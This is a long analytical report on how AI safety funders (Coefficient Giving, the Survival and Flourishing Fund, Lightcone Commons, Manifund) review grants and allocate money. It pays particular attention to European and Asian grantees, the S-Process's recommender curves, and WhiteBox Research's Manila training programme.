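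- Updates: news that raises or lowers the expected impact of the grant, such as a published paper or a failed hire.
- Lessons: changes to the investigator's view of how to give well. Davis expected these to be rare, since a grant with a 50% chance of success that fails shouldn't change anyone's mind about much.
- Impact: major milestones that the funder is reasonably confident made the world better or worse.

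When the grant neared its end, the investigator used these notes in a shortened renewal process. It skipped a step required for new grants, getting approval to show "strong interest" in the grantee. The investigator tried to answer the questions left open in the original investigation and scored the predictions made at the time as true or false, then decided whether the project deserved more work and whether its strategy should change.

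For ESPR in 2019, this would have meant a page or two of internal notes, perhaps on how many of its 40 places the camp had filled and whether any alumni had moved towards AI safety. Such notes would meet the definition of a documented review if people outside Coefficient Giving could read them.

The funder had originally planned to publish in-depth reviews of every grant. Davis said it dropped them because closely tracking each grant isn't very informative under hits-based giving. A grantee can do everything it promised and still not change the world. Davis thought this especially true of fieldbuilding and advocacy, where a single grant rarely lasts long enough to show clear success or failure. A summer camp for 17-year-olds is an extreme case, because the results that matter may take ten years. However, the funder continued to review grants internally because it found the reviews useful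 for renewals, so the limits on what a review can find out better explain why the reviews became shorter than why they became private. Davis's only comment on making them private was that the funder would prioritise publishing unusually clear or large lessons and impacts.

Most of the policy still held in 2026. According to the April version of Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff commonly check in with grantees every six months, by phone or through a form, though smaller grants may have no check-ins. Each renewal requires a new investigation, which focuses on progress since the last grant and is sometimes faster than the first. Investigators can still skip the strong-interest step for a renewal, but only if the new grant isn't significantly larger than the old one. A ninefold increase like ESPR's would not have met that condition. The description doesn't mention scoring predictions.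 Staff may still do it, but the funder no longer says publicly that they do.

By default, Coefficient Giving doesn't ask grantees for written reports. But American rules on sending charitable money abroad often require them from foreign nonprofits, so a group in Prague may have to write an annual report when its American counterpart doesn't. These reports go to an intermediary, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that it typically never sees the reports, doesn't use them in renewal decisions, and would like grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. The person deciding on a renewal learns about the grantee mainly from the calls, so the decision depends heavily on how well the grantee explains itself in spoken English to someone who may never have visited.

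Foreign grantees also wait longer for their money. According to Coefficient Giving, the median time from formal approval to payment in 2024 was 40 days for foreign nonprofits and 22 for American ones. For universities, it was 76 days abroad and 50 in the United States. If a renewal comes late, a small group in Europe is therefore more likely to run out of cash than one in California that the funder rates equally.

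### How well the staff predicted results

The funder has published only the forecasts from this internal record, and only in aggregate. Staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*. An investigator might estimate a 60% chance that a grantee will hire analysts within three months, or an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant.

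*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the predictions that staff had made by 16 March 2022 across all the funder's causes. Of these 2,850 predictions, 1,345 were ready to score. Staff had scored 382 as true and 361 as false, marked 115 as not assessed, and not yet reviewed the other 487. The results are based on the 743 scored as true or false.

Prieto first checked calibration, meaning whether events that staff considered 70% likely, for example, happened about 70% of the time. The predictions were broadly well calibrated, except those made with more than 90% confidence. Only slightly more than half of those came true, but there were just eight. In a later comment, Prieto fitted a line through the calibration results. The 95% interval for its slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1, where 1 would mean no overconfidence, so staff were probably a little overconfident overall.

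The staff's forecasts were less impressive on accuracy. Prieto measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Someone who gives a milestone a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the grantee meets it and 0.49 if not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The staff averaged 0.217, about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score by giving every event either a 68% or a 32% chance. Prieto noted that untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, had scored 0.21, though on different questions.

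The staff knew roughly how uncertain they were but were not very good at predicting which events would happen. A renewal depends on the second skill. The study doesn't show that investigators lack it, because they made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes at the start of a grant, while a renewal decision comes after a year or two of calls. But it gives little reason to assume that their private judgement is reliable enough to go unchecked.

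Prieto acknowledged two weaknesses in the data. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could have picked easy events or read ambiguous results generously, perhaps without noticing. Many overdue predictions belonged to active grants and were waiting for the renewal write-up, so the scored ones are not a random sample. This delay is a good sign for the 2018 policy, because it suggests that scoring at renewal was normal practice four years later.

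The study compares results by focus area and time horizon but not by region. One of its sample predictions gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides Britain by January 2018, but Prieto doesn't report whether it came true. A regional breakdown might not have detected a difference between Europe and California unless it was large. If European AI safety grants had supplied 40 scored predictions, all made at 70%, chance alone could easily have moved the share that came true by 12 percentage points in either direction.

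### The dispute over unpublished reviews

Critics of the short pages object that outsiders can't check a review they can't read. If an investigator has misread a grantee's results, the people best placed to notice, such as researchers in the same country, never see the mistake. Other funders learn only that Coefficient Giving funded the grantee again. For a group in Warsaw with few contacts in Berkeley, a frank paragraph from the largest funder about how the group used its last grant would be better evidence than most references.

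Holden Karnofsky, then one of the funder's leaders, set out its main defence of limiting what it publishes in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016). He argued that the funder's reasons had become too complicated to explain without a lot of work. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk deserved philanthropic money, and they gave only a broad outline. The public offered few useful criticisms, and most of the good feedback came from specialists the funder already talked to. In controversial areas, publishing could also help a grantee's opponents or invite harassment. In *The Story Behind Our New Name*, Coefficient Giving looked back on its early habits and concluded that "radical transparency didn't scale well".

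Some of the reasons for publishing less are convincing. Coefficient Giving withholds certain grants because the recipients live under governments with a history of targeting people who run charitable projects, and outside readers' curiosity doesn't justify that risk. It is also fair to worry that an investigator who expects the grantee to read a review may leave out the most useful sentence, and that a lukewarm public verdict from the largest funder could force a small organisation to close. But the funder has written separate internal and public write-ups since 2016, so publishing a milder version needn't make the internal one less candid. It also published its low opinion of CFAR's management even though CFAR's staff had reviewed the text first.

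The argument about specialist feedback is weaker for distant grantees because it depends on the funder already talking to the people who know most about a project. That is plausible for a laboratory in Berkeley, but some of the people who know most about a European youth programme are teachers, local organisers and former participants, whom a funder in San Francisco would be unlikely to contact.

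By 2026, the need for speed had become the stronger reason. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and says staff time is the main limit on its work. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million across technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. Polishing a public explanation takes an investigator's time away from the next grant, and if Coefficient Giving is right about the timing, the delay could do more harm than a few bad renewals.

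But speed also makes the criticism more serious, now that an investigator usually needs only one colleague's sign-off. At renewal, the investigator is often the person who chose the grantee, made the calls and wrote the predictions. The funder argues that whoever has the most context should decide, and it has cut steps especially for grants clearly above its bar. That is reasonable when staff know a team well, but it works less well when they know it only from two phone calls a year. A second reader, from inside or outside the funder, is more useful in those cases.

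Published reviews can be short, and Davis covered several grants in a few sentences each. One programme aimed to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States but helped 58, partly because American farms were less interested than expected, and the funder did not renew it. No comparable review exists for ESPR, although a ninefold increase looks like the kind of informative case Davis wanted to publish.

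If a short review like that takes three hours of staff time, including the grantee's corrections, reviewing all 226 grants that the *AI safety funder bulletin* counted in 2025 would take about 680 hours, or a third of one person's working year. The real figure would be lower, because not all of those grants were renewals. Reviewing a random tenth would take around 70 hours, about what Karnofsky spent on his two posts. That is little time for an organisation of this size, though it still matters when investigators are the bottleneck. Breaking down the scored predictions by region would take even less time and wouldn't expose any individual grantee.

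## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns evaluators' scores into grants

A European group can win a large grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund if one member of a panel is enthusiastic and the rest have no opinion, whereas at Coefficient Giving it has to convince an investigator and usually one colleague. The fund designed its S-Process (short for "Simulation Process") to "generally favor funding things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and warns that the results don't represent the panel's average view.

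### From application to grant

Applicants use one form to apply for both the funding round and a speculation grant. A speculation grant is an early payment approved by a speculator, someone whom Tallinn or one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers trusts to make such decisions. The fund guarantees a place in the round only to applicants who have received a speculation grant. Recommenders can add others, but over 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had one.

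Speculation grants also spare small groups a long wait, since most arrive within a month of approval, while a round takes six to eight months. The fund subtracts the speculation grant from any larger sum the panel later recommends, but the grantee keeps the grant if the panel recommends less.

Recommenders then declare their conflicts of interest, skim the applications and claim the ones they want to investigate. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about an applicant but can't fund it. This does little harm to a well-known American group, because another recommender will often fund it instead. But a group in Prague may have only one recommender who knows its work, and that person may well be a friend or former colleague.

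For each application they evaluate, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in four rounds, reports that the core of the process has stayed the same since his first round in 2021, apart from a new preliminary stage. In 2021, recommenders used software to set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent between them. Recommenders discuss the applicants they disagree about and revise their curves until the last meeting.

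Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs. The software then simulates every recommender spending their share, a little at a time, on whichever applicant they value most at that point. Money from any recommender counts toward an applicant's total, so once one recommender has funded an applicant, it becomes a lower priority for the others.

### An example with three applicants

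Suppose two recommenders, Anna and Ben, have $300,000 to divide among groups in Prague, London and Berkeley. They agree that the first dollar to the London or Berkeley group is worth 16 points, and that the value falls by one point for every $10,000 the group receives. Anna also knows the Prague group and values its first dollar at 19 points, with the same rate of decline. Ben has never heard of it and leaves its curve blank.

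If Anna and Ben each direct $150,000, Ben splits his money between London and Berkeley. Anna funds Prague first and gives to the others only when she values their next dollar as much as Prague's. Prague ends up with $120,000 and the other two with $90,000 each. Anna then values the next dollar at 7 points in all three places (19 − 12 for Prague, 16 − 9 for the others).

With a third of the budget, Anna would spend her whole $100,000 on Prague. With a tenth, she would give Prague $30,000. With two thirds, she would give Prague no more than $120,000, because beyond that point she would rather fund London and Berkeley.

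So far a blank has the same effect as a zero, since Ben spends nothing on Prague either way. The difference matters for the Synthetic Mean Recommender, an extra simulated panel member whose curves average everyone else's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives all recommenders equal influence on this average, but doesn't specify in its description of the 2025 round how it treats a blank. If a blank counts as zero, the average curve for Prague starts at 9.5 points and falls by half a point per $10,000. If the average leaves Ben out, it is the same as Anna's curve.

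| Who directs the $300,000 | Prague | London | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna 10%, Ben 90% | $30,000 | $135,000 | $135,000 |
| Anna one third, Ben two thirds | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Anna and Ben half each | $120,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Anna two thirds, Ben one third | $120,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Mean recommender, blank counts as zero | $85,000 | $107,500 | $107,500 |
| Mean recommender, blank left out | $120,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

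A larger panel widens the gap. Suppose there were twelve recommenders who all agreed about the other two groups, but eleven of them left Prague blank. A mean recommender that counted blanks as zeros would give Prague $10,000.

The curves also favor applicants who ask for a lot, so a frugal group in a cheap city can get less money by saying how little it needs. Suppose Anna believed the Prague group could use twice as much money, so that its value fell by only half a point per $10,000. With half the budget, she would now give the group her entire $150,000, although she values its first dollar the same as before.

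### The 2025 round and its European recipients

Six of the twelve recommenders in 2025 served on the Main Track. Three served on the Freedom Track, which covers ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and three on the Fairness Track, which covers ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. Recommenders often funded applications outside their own track. Together they recommended $34.33 million, more than the $10–20 million the Survival and Flourishing Fund had estimated. Speculators had already paid some grantees a total of $0.59 million more than the recommenders later recommended, bringing expected payments to $34.92 million.

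The three Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, an average of about $4.7 million each. The average was $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. An applicant backed by a recommender on the Freedom Track thus had access to almost eight times as much money as one backed by a recommender on the Fairness Track. Few applicants could have planned for this, since the fund had estimated $2–4 million for each of these two tracks.

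The fund names the charity that receives each grant, but not the country where the work happens. The table includes six groups that are European organisations or have organisers in continental Europe, and three projects that received money through a Czech or German charity. The amounts include matching pledges, which the fund pays only if the grantee raises money from other donors.

| Recipient | Recommended | Of which matching pledge | From Main Track | From Freedom Track | Reason for inclusion |
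|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) | $706,000 | $306,000 | $17,000 | $689,000 | Works in Prague |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $400,000 | None | $400,000 | $0 | Works in Geneva |
| SaferAI | $311,000 | $111,000 | $0 | $307,000 | Works in Paris |
| OAISIS | $251,000 | None | $197,000 | $55,000 | German receiving charity |
| AI Safety Camp | $200,000 | $110,000 | $0 | $200,000 | Organisers in Europe |
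| Live Theory | $128,000 | $70,000 | $69,000 | $59,000 | Czech receiving charity |
| Stichting Legal Safety Lab | $101,000 | None | $101,000 | $0 | Dutch foundation |
| FABRIC | $85,000 | $75,000 | $85,000 | $0 | Czech association |
| Amplifying AI Safety | $30,000 | None | $0 | $30,000 | Czech receiving charity |

These nine recommendations total $2.212 million, or 6.4% of the $34.33 million. The share falls to 5.3% without the three projects whose only link to Europe is the charity receiving the money. The Future Society ($336,000) and AI Standards Lab with Holtman Systems Research ($328,000) work on European AI rules but receive their money through American charities. Adding both to the nine would raise the share to 8.4%. These figures don't show whether the panel treated Europeans fairly, because the fund hasn't published how many European groups applied or how much they asked for.

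Some of the grants depended on the recipients raising money from other donors. The fund promised ACS $1.50 for every dollar it raised elsewhere, so ACS had to raise $204,000 before the end of 2025 to collect the full matching pledge. Only $10,000 of the grant to FABRIC, which runs the ESPR camp that Open Philanthropy supported with millions, didn't depend on other donors. Matching pledges made up about 30% of the European groups' money, similar to the 28% for the whole round.

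The European grants depended on a few enthusiastic recommenders. Freedom Track recommenders supplied 61% of the money for the nine groups, compared with 41% across the whole round. Nearly all of ACS's grant came from that track, and therefore from at most three people. The Synthetic Mean Recommender allocated $3.58 million to 31 of the 88 listed recipients, but none to the nine. If every recipient had been equally likely to get money from it, the chance of all nine getting nothing would have been about 2%. Perhaps most recommenders had no opinion of these groups and the software treated the blanks as zeros, or perhaps they had looked at the groups and were unimpressed. The published totals don't show which.

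Applicants may find it harder to reach the panel than to convince it. The organisers say the 2025 round had about 120 proposals, and the list has nearly three quarters as many recommendations. Most rejections therefore probably happened earlier, when speculators chose whom to support. Eight of the nine European recipients had speculation grants, typically of $10,000–30,000. The list shows none for OAISIS, so it may have been one of the few applicants that a recommender added directly.

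### How much recommenders can find out

Mowshowitz reports that in 2026 the fund asked its recommenders for 30 hours of work, and the panel had more than 200 applications. That allows about nine minutes per application if no time goes to meetings. He has consistently spent longer than asked, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time even though he had evaluated many of the applicants before. He could not keep so many applications in his head at once and thought the process was "clearly breaking down", although his overall view of it remained positive.

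A fellow recommender named Zach is more critical in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). An early task was to glance at 150–200 applications in an hour and score each from 0 to 4, which allowed about 20 seconds per application. Zach probably read none in full, and often saw colleagues working from AI-generated summaries. Some recommenders also misunderstood the curves. One experienced recommender first drew curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then changed some of them when Zach objected. A recommender who thought this might be about them replied that the choice made more sense in context, but agreed with the overall criticism.

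The organisers answered that recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it means a recommender can meet all the fund's requirements without forming an opinion on three quarters of the applicants. Blanks are therefore normal, and an unfamiliar group in Prague or Warsaw could easily receive one.

Recommenders who are short of time rely on what they already know. On the six-person panel in late 2021, existing impressions of people and organisations had a large influence. The recommenders investigated only some applicants, usually with one person spending a few hours, and some six- and seven-figure grants had little research behind them. Applicants benefited a lot if a recommender knew them or trusted somebody who did. Distant applicants are therefore at the same disadvantage as at the Long-Term Future Fund,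 but with less time per application to overcome it.

Mowshowitz did not rely only on personal contact. In that 2021 round, he was willing to fund EuroBiostasis, a cryopreservation group outside AI safety, because it had a clear goal and was testing which techniques worked. He also thought the other applicants were weak overall. His 2026 report and Zach's criticism don't discuss European groups, so neither is evidence that recommenders held them to a different standard.

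Zach complains that nobody at the fund is responsible for following a grantee from one year to the next, which matters more for repeat applicants. Recommenders don't normally see what professional grantmakers know about a grantee, and most of the 2026 recommenders were new to the task and had little training. Even so, Zach guesses that the fund's grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

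### Many judges and few public reasons

For every proposal they evaluate, recommenders add some kind of note to the curve with their reasons and give the applicant some feedback, one of the organisers said in a discussion of the Lightcone Commons launch. The fund keeps the notes private but publishes the amounts from each track, the names of recommenders who agree to be identified (nine of twelve in 2025), and an asterisk beside any grant that a recommender wanted to disown. None of the nine European grants has an asterisk. The 2025 results don't include an assessment of what earlier grants achieved.

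The fund allows recommenders to publish their own curves and notes if they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. Mowshowitz has come closest to showing the public how the panel works from the inside, with his 2024 and 2025 guides for donors to nonprofits. But his opinions can't explain grants that resulted from other recommenders' evaluations.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated how a larger budget would have been divided under the same curves. With $5 million more, SaferAI would have received another $70,000 and Epistea, the Czech charity that receives ACS's money, another $50,000. With $15 million more, SaferAI would have received an extra $240,000 and Epistea an extra $190,000, and OAISIS's German charity would have received $300,000. These results show donors that someone on the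 panel thought these groups could use more money, but they don't include the reasons.

A panel like this can partly offset applicants' distance from the funder. Suppose each recommender has a 10% chance of knowing a Prague group's work well enough to support it. With twelve independent recommenders, the group has a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12) of finding at least one supporter. If the recommenders have the same friends and read the same websites, the chance is much closer to 10%. Choosing recommenders from different networks therefore helps European applicants more than adding more people from Berkeley.

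The same arithmetic also helps bad projects. If each of the twelve recommenders has a 5% chance of badly overrating a worthless project, there is a 46% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95^12), and that person alone can fund it. Discussion should catch some of these mistakes, but only if another recommender knows enough to object. A project in Prague that only one recommender understands is more likely to be overlooked, and if that person overrates it, nobody else may be able to correct them.

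For a first grant, the benefit of having many judges probably outweighs the lack of public reasons, at least for applicants without powerful friends. Public reasons matter more for a large later grant, because by then the applicant has results that a short explanation could cover, and the supporter may have left the panel. The notes already exist, so the fund could publish the main supporter's note for its largest grants with little extra work, anonymously if necessary.

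### What Lightcone Commons changes

On Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, funders rank the evaluators they trust, the projects they like, or both. If two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $3 million wants to give a Prague group up to $100,000, and a funder with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller one pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

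Habryka dropped the rule that applicants needed a speculation grant to be treated equally, shortened the form to four required sections, and planned a round every three months. Funders can still let chosen people make quick grants, which the next round repays if it also supports the project. Evaluators may ignore applications outside their expertise and can recommend groups that never applied, so a specialist in European policy could put forward an institute in Geneva. But if no evaluator knows much about Central Europe, none has to read more than what the platform's screening team reports about an application from Warsaw.

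The platform could also fix part of the memory problem. Lightcone Commons encourages evaluators to share their assessments with all participating funders and evaluators, and plans to show past comments on an applicant in later rounds. Someone deciding whether to renew ACS's funding could then read what an earlier evaluator hoped it would achieve. The public still couldn't read these assessments, and evaluators can restrict who sees sensitive ones.

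Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000, whether the money goes to two large organisations in Berkeley or twenty small ones across Europe. Habryka expects at least 40–50 hours of work at the start and 20–30 more each round. An evaluator who spends ten extra hours checking a small group in Warsaw earns nothing more for it, unless funders notice the work and trust that evaluator with more money next time.

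## What is on record about grants in Asia

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended nearly $2.5 million for three organisations that work, or probably work, in Asia. Its public list has one line for each recommendation, with the amount, the receiving charity and the words "general support". WhiteBox Research, a training programme in Manila, raised about $169,000. Its record is much fuller because it applied on Manifund, where anyone can read a funder's reasons, another user's objections and the founders' progress reports.

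| Date or round | Grantee | Source of money | Amount | Reasons and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | ALTER, Israel | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $400,000 | Database line only |
| 2023 | WhiteBox Research, Manila | Manifund regrantor and small donors | $12,420 | Regrantor's reasons and doubts; progress and final reports |
| November 2023 | WhiteBox Research | Long-Term Future Fund | $61,460 | Amount reported by the grantee |
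| Late 2023 | ALTER | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $23,000 | Database line only |
| 2024 | WhiteBox Research | Small donors on Manifund | $2,005 | Second application; final report |
| September 2024 | WhiteBox Research | Long-Term Future Fund | $93,200 | Amount reported by the grantee |
| 2025 | ALTER | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $82,000 | Database line and amounts by track |
| 2025 | Singapore AI Safety Hub | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $336,000 | Database line and amounts by track |
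| 2026 | Singapore AI Safety Hub | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $970,000 | Database line only |
| 2026 | Neo Research, probably Singapore | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $667,000 | Database line only |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's amounts include $668,000 in matching pledges. The table leaves out Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, so it is a poor guide to how much AI safety money reaches Asia.

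### Singapore and Israel

The Singapore AI Safety Hub had broader support on the 2025 panel than any of the nine European recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund attributes $192,000 of the hub's grant to the Main Track and $29,000 to the Fairness Track, so at least two recommenders backed it. Another $116,000, about a third of the total, came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated average of the panel, which gave the European recipients nothing. Several recommenders probably rated the hub well if the software counts blank ratings as zeros, but a few high ratings could have produced this amount if it ignores blanks.

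A year later the fund recommended almost three times as much for the hub. More than half of the new sum is a matching pledge, and the part that doesn't depend on other donors rose from $300,000 to $474,000. The list doesn't describe what the hub did with the first grant, but it does show one small sign of growth. In 2025 another organisation, Impact Academy, received the money on the hub's behalf. By 2026 the hub had its own legal entity, which also received the grant for Neo Research. Jaan Tallinn alone financed both Singapore grants, although Dustin Moskovitz contributed to many others in that round. Tallinn was also the only source of the grant to METR, a well-known American group that tests AI models, so his being the sole funder is no sign of doubt about Asia in particular.

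Funding for ALTER, an Israeli association, fell by contrast. It received $400,000 in early 2022, $23,000 in late 2023 and $82,000 in 2025, and it does not appear among the 2026 recommendations. The recommenders may have been disappointed with its work, or ALTER may have asked for less, found other donors or met a less sympathetic panel. The list gives no way to tell which. Another funder could easily take the decline as a sign of poor results, though the cause may have been unrelated.

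The 2025 panel's final recommendation added only a $22,000 matching pledge to the $60,000 speculation grant ALTER had already received. Both came from the Freedom Track.

### China, Japan and India

None of the fund's recommendations from 2019 to 2026 went to a group identifiable as based in mainland China or Japan. Neither Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, nor AI Safety Asia is on the list. These records cover only one funder. The nearest entry for India is $115,000 for Emergent Ventures India in late 2021, paid through the Mercatus Center in the United States, and its stated purpose does not mention AI. Money for India also faces a practical obstacle, described in the warning on Lightcone Commons.

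The fund has paid openly for work on China when the recipient was a Western organisation. In 2024 it listed $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum and, through a separate committee, $500,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The Oxford China Policy Lab, which is based in a main hub, is listed in five rounds between 2022 and 2026 for a total of $2.8 million, more than all the Asian grants in the table combined.

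### How Manifund works

Manifund began its regranting programme in 2023 with about $2 million to give away in six months. Most of it came from an anonymous donor, although Manifund publishes almost everything else. Donors divide their money among regrantors, and the first 14 regrantors had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. An applicant posts a plan, a budget, the team's background and the most likely ways the project could fail. A regrantor who supports the project commits money and writes an explanation, and other users can donate or ask questions underneath.

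Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legitimate, legal and within the platform's mission. The regrantor judges the grant's merit, and Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. Grantees post updates and a final report on the same page. Anyone can therefore compare the plan with the results, though the grantee writes the account of the results.

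When the programme launched, Ozzie Gooen, who had evaluated grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, suggested hiring someone to gather information on applicants, follow up with grantees and do simple evaluations. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, was open to the idea. Such a person would be especially useful for distant projects, where the grantee's own posts may be a regrantor's only source of information after the grant is made.

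### WhiteBox Research's first application

In WhiteBox Research's *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila* (2023), three Filipinos asked for $73,460, or at least $34,700 for a shorter version. They wanted to train 10 to 15 people in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. They argued that Manila suited the program because it had low rents, English speakers and easy visas, and because many talented people in Southeast Asia could not afford to move to London or Berkeley.

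The application listed verifiable targets. The trainees were to win at least third place in an interpretability hackathon or an equally credible contest, publish three to five good research posts, and solve at least one problem from interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's list of 200. By the end of the grant, at least three of them were to be able to do serious research, for example by getting into MATS, a competitive research training programme linked to the hubs.

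The first detailed response came from Gaurav Yadav, a community organiser who was not offering money. He knew Brian Tan, one of the founders, from online discussions and email, and expected him to carry out his plans. But he doubted that short research sprints were a good way to learn, thought interpretability might already be crowded, and worried that only one member of the team had formal experience in the field. The founders replied that they would recruit a research adviser, and that quick attempts at a problem would show trainees which approaches were dead ends.

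Renan Araujo, a regrantor, then gave $12,000. He had spoken to Tan months earlier, and he spoke to the whole team on the day he wrote his explanation. That call, which partly covered Yadav's concerns, made him more confident. He liked the region's size and geopolitical importance and knew of no other group doing this work there. He was also impressed by how organised Tan seemed, although he knew less about the other two founders, Clark Urzo and Kriz Tahimic.

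Araujo also had detailed doubts. The founders were junior and had never run such a programme. They had not yet heard back from some of the people they hoped would help, including Nanda. Graduates might make AI more capable instead of safer, and the same money might achieve more near an existing hub. He answered the last objection by saying that funders had tried few programmes outside the hubs, so even a disappointing result would teach them something. This is a good argument for a first grant of $12,000, provided that somebody looks at the result, but it gets weaker with each later grant.

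### What the trainees achieved

WhiteBox soon raised more money from another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, which approved $61,460 in November 2023. Training didn't begin until three months later, so this decision was also based on the people and the plan. The programme accepted 13 of its 53 applicants. Those accepted had an average age of 21, and one was a silver medallist in the International Olympiad in Informatics. To get in, they had to solve visual puzzles, write essays about AI safety, complete coding problems that were tricky even with GPT-4's help, and sit an interview.

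In its second Manifund application, in mid-2024, WhiteBox Research reported on its two-month training phase. Ten of the 13 trainees had gone on to the research phase. Four trainees, advised by a WhiteBox employee, came third in a hackathon on testing AI systems. The same employee won another hackathon with a fifth trainee and one other person. Apart Research, which ran both contests, invited all five trainees to join its research programme. Ten participants rated how likely they were to recommend the training, giving an average of 9.5 out of 10.

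The third-place finish roughly met the target set in 2023. The first-place finish is weaker evidence about the training, because a staff member was on the winning team. The ratings show that the ten people who responded enjoyed the programme. Selection is a larger problem, because someone who wins olympiad medals at school might do well in a hackathon after two months of studying alone. WhiteBox had turned away 40 applicants, and following the strongest of them for a year would have provided an inexpensive but imperfect comparison.

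WhiteBox also published forecasts for the rest of 2024, made by averaging the probabilities of three team members and assuming full funding for a second cohort:

- 54% that trainees would solve, or make substantial progress on, at least four of the listed problems by the end of September
- 75% that at least one would get into a research fellowship, role or grant that took up at least half their working time, and would not have done so without the programme
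- 79% that at least four would be spending ten hours a week on further study or research

WhiteBox had made its career target easier. In 2023 it wanted three people capable of serious research. By spring 2024 it hoped to get one person into a full-time fellowship, and a few months later a half-time place with Apart Research was enough. It explained the last change by saying that the most prestigious fellowships might be too hard to enter by the end of the year. Over the same period, its target for solved problems rose from one to four. A funder who read only the latest application would see sensible goals with honest probabilities, but would need the older one to see what had changed.

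WhiteBox's second application asked for $136,240, or $86,400 for a smaller programme. Fourteen donations on Manifund, from $10 to $575, raised only $2,005. Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors who give jointly, rejected WhiteBox, and another network showed no interest. Funders' lists leave out rejections like these, so outsiders have few other ways to learn of them. In September 2024, just after the first cohort finished, the Long-Term Future Fund approved another $93,200, enough for the smaller programme.

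In his final reports on Manifund, Tan accounted for the first Manifund grant ($8,836.55 for salaries and $3,583.45 for running costs), linked to WhiteBox's own retrospective on the first cohort, and apologised for the delay in closing the projects. He did not score the three forecasts. His posts about the Long-Term Future Fund give the amounts of its two grants but not its reasons for making them. That fund supplied $154,660, or 91% of the money WhiteBox raised, and Araujo's explanation covers another 7%.

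### What stood in for local knowledge

Araujo had run a talent programme in Brazil for a year and a half, and he drew on that experience to judge a plan for the Philippines. The experience was relevant because both programmes looked for able people far from the hubs, but it wasn't enough to judge whether these three founders were the right people in Manila. He mentioned two calls but no visit.

The founders tried to fill the gap with connections that a funder in London or Berkeley would recognise. Urzo had taken part online in a MATS programme. Tan worked as a contractor for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Callum McDougall, a co-founder of the training programme ARENA, had agreed to advise the founders. The application named eight referees, including the technical lead of MATS, Tan's manager, and a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses in AI safety. Even the two local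 referees came from Effective Altruism Philippines, which Tan had helped to found, and none of the eight was a professor or an employer in Manila.

Araujo did not mention contacting any of the referees, so their names may have served mainly as a signal. Equally good teachers at a university in Manila with no ties to effective altruism could not have offered such a list. An applicant can therefore live 11,000 kilometres from Berkeley and still belong to the funders' network, much like the Europeans whose supporters were in Oxford.

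By the second application, WhiteBox had evidence that depended less on who knew the founders. Hackathon judges could assess the trainees' work directly, and another organisation decides who gets a place in an outside research programme. This evidence is still not fully independent. Apart Research ran both contests and issued the invitations, so an evaluator should count the prizes and the invitations as one organisation's opinion. Tan also later urged funders to support Apart, partly because his trainees had used its events, though there is nothing improper in that.

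Grants and donations for the first cohort came to $73,880 in 2023, or about $5,700 for each person accepted. To answer Araujo's question of whether the money would do more near a hub, someone would need the same figure for a programme in London or Berkeley and a record of what its participants did afterwards.

### Weak scrutiny or discretion

The available evidence does not support either of two possible explanations for the thin record across Asia as a whole. One is that funders look less closely at distant grantees. The other is that they look closely but keep quiet to protect people whom publicity could harm, especially in work involving China.

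WhiteBox is a counterexample to the first. Araujo explained a $12,000 grant at much greater length than the Long-Term Future Fund had explained $17,900 for a workshop in Zürich. He admitted that he would have liked to hear from somebody who had run similar programmes, but that gap in the scrutiny had more to do with expertise than distance. One public case cannot show how carefully funders treated projects that never appeared on Manifund, and a team willing to publish its plans and argue with critics is probably better prepared than most.

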